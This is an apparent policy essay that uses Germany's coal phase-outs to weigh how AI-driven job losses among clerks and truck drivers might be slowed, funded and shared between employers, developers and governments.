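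A government can schedule the end of coal because it knows where every power station is and can order each one to shut. It has no similar list of the tasks that next year's AI models will be able to do. Developers have a better idea, so they take on some of the duty to give workers notice. But they can't promise a date, because they don't control when employers buy the software or what rivals will release. Even official dates can move. Two years after Germany set its 2038 coal deadline, the governing parties introduced a bill to end lignite power sooner in the Rhineland (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung des Braunkohleausstiegs im Rheinischen Revier*, 2022).

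The coal comparison is hard to use against developers. If the clerks are like coal miners and the insurer is like the mine's owner, a developer is like a wind turbine maker. Neither Germany nor Spain asked turbine makers to slow down or to support miners. A participant in the Delphi study of AI experts made the same point about solar cells.

There are two reasons to expect more of an AI developer than of a turbine maker. The developer sells its product directly to the clerks' employer, often so that the employer can do without them, whereas a turbine maker does not deal with the mine. German turbine makers could also see that the government had a plan for the miners, and a developer can leave clerks to the government in good conscience only if the government has a plan for them too.

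Displaced workers are easier to help when they live close together. Germany can build a research centre in Lusatia, a lignite region near the Polish border, because thousands of coal workers live nearby. Insurance clerks are spread over hundreds of towns, and some of the people who process claims for American insurers live in Manila. These workers would need help they can use wherever they live, such as wage insurance or a training grant. Being spread out is an advantage, however, if AI threatens only one occupation, because a clerk in Chicago has many more employers nearby than a miner in a small town.

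The owners of Germany's coal plants lost money by having to close them early, so the government compensated them. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI makes money, so it doesn't need compensation and can afford to contribute to the cost. Taxpayers may still have to pay when, for example, a translation agency closes and has no savings to share. But where an employer, a developer or their customers gain from replacing workers, the comparison with coal gives no reason for taxpayers to cover the whole cost.

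### Should the old jobs go slowly, or should the AI arrive slowly?

Dimon described two different policies when he said "Phase it in" and "You can't lay off two million truckers tomorrow." The first would admit driverless trucks gradually, while the second would admit them at once but remove the drivers' jobs gradually. Only the second fits his statement that nobody was going to slow AI down, although Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’* presents him as asking for the first.

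Germany chose to phase out coal slowly, but it wanted wind and solar farms as soon as possible, and nobody proposed building fewer of them to protect miners. The dockers' agreement of 1960 similarly allowed mechanization while protecting the workers.

The costs differ too. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks at $60,000 a year each. It can buy software that does all their work for $2 million a year, but it has agreed to reduce their number by only ten a year.

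| First-year cost | Software arrives at once | Software arrives over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Remaining 90 clerks | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Total | $7.4 million | $5.6 million |

In the first column, the insurer pays an extra $1.8 million for software to do work that its clerks could have done. This makes sense only if the software does the job much better or the clerks can do other useful work. Otherwise it is cheaper to introduce the software slowly.

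If driverless trucks prevent deaths, there is a strong case for using them immediately and paying the drivers to retrain or do other work. The more benefits a product has beyond saving wages, the stronger the case for protecting the workers while allowing the product, rather than delaying it.

However, a rule against layoffs has a serious weakness, because it wouldn't affect a new haulage company that had never hired drivers. Such a company could buy 1,000 driverless trucks and undercut older companies that were still paying drivers. If those companies went bankrupt, their drivers would lose their jobs anyway. To prevent this, a government could limit the number of driverless trucks, or tax them and use the money to help companies keep their drivers. It would be harder to do the same for software, because insurance claims settled by an AI are harder to count than trucks.

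The two policies, slowing job cuts and slowing the technology's arrival, also fall to different people. Employers decide how quickly to remove jobs, so the coal precedent mostly supports a duty for them and for the governments that regulate them. A developer can help slow the arrival of its product by selling it in stages, but coal phase-outs offer no precedent for that because people wanted more of the energy sources that replaced coal.

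### What if AI reaches many occupations at once?

Dimon's two million drivers might be a small part of the problem. On 1 December 2026, bdnews24 ran the headline *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years*. Disruption can mean that a job changes rather than disappears. But if even a quarter of those jobs disappeared, six million people would be looking for new ones, three times as many as in the truck example.

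The case for going slowly should be stronger for AI than it was for coal, because a sudden loss of work is worse when other occupations are shrinking at the same time. This is the best reply to anyone who says that AI is too different from coal for the comparison to matter. But the usual ways of going slowly also depend on other occupations.

At a reallocation rate of 4% a year, employers needed about 17 years to halve the number of clerks without dismissing anybody. If half of the jobs clerks used to move into were also disappearing, the rate would drop to 2% and the same reduction would take about 34 years. Giving clerks that extra time would make customers, rivals and shareholders wait twice as long for the savings.

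Money would also be harder to find. About 20,000 Germans worked directly in lignite mines and power stations when the country was planning its phase-out, so €40 billion for their regions comes to around €2 million per worker. Most of it pays for shared infrastructure, so the figure is a poor guide to what a displaced worker needs. But even a fortieth of that, €50,000 each, would cost €300 billion for six million people. Governments would have to find this money while collecting less tax on wages.

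Taxes on the gains from AI could make it easier to fund support for displaced workers. Coal phase-outs offered no similar gains to tax, because closing a power station doesn't make a country richer. But judging by the German coal regions, spending can lag years behind a promise.

A government could also stagger the change by occupation. If it let AI replace claims clerks for five years while limiting its use in payroll and bookkeeping, some clerks could move into those jobs, or into care work before too many other people applied. But somebody would have to decide whose jobs went first, and well-organised professions such as law would probably persuade them to put their jobs last.

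Germany and Spain dealt with small groups of workers and could draw on large economies that were mostly unaffected. Their phase-outs therefore support the aim of gradual change more than the belief that anyone could manage it across most office work.

### What is delay worth if no new work appears?

Germany's hard-coal mines are a closer match for AI than its coal power stations. From the late 1950s, imported oil and coal began to undercut them. Like the clerks, the miners faced harm from competition, and the government responded by slowing that harm. Böttger and her colleagues note that customers helped pay for this through the "coal penny", a charge on their electricity bills.

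German hard-coal mining employed about 600,000 people in 1957, and the last mine closed in December 2018. Subsidies to the industry came to more than €100 billion. In the later decades, mining companies mostly avoided compulsory redundancies by moving miners to other pits and letting them retire early. But the Ruhr, where most of the mines were, still has some of the highest unemployment in western Germany. The slow phase-out gave many miners time to reach retirement, but the region didn't gain enough new jobs for the generations after them.

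The planned phase-out worked for the miners because it lasted sixty years. If insurance clerks were spread evenly between the ages of 22 and 67 and retired at 67, a five-year delay would let about 11% of them retire before their jobs ended, and a fifteen-year delay about 33%. If no other jobs appeared, the delay would only postpone unemployment for the rest.

Delay would be an expensive way to provide them with an income. In the example based on Lehr and Restrepo's pricing model, a year's delay cost customers and the developer about three times the wages it preserved for the clerks. That might be worth it only if the clerks could use the year to move into new careers.

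Some people would still prefer the delay, because a job can give them company, a routine and the feeling of being needed. These benefits would be weaker if everybody knew that the software could do the work and that a clerk was only there because of a rule. A shorter working week or paid community work might provide some of them without making customers wait.

A better reason for delay is that it preserves workers' bargaining power. An insurer that still depends on its clerks has to listen when they threaten to strike, and a government that still depends on taxes from their wages has a reason to keep them content. The New York printers got jobs for life while publishers still wanted their agreement to automate. Clerks could use similar power to win a permanent share of the income from AI, through a public fund or a guaranteed income.

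A legislature that slowed AI would have to use the extra time before it ran out. If it spent a ten-year delay arguing about whether job losses were coming, a clerk who is 25 today would be 35 when her job ended, with no other job to go to and no replacement income.
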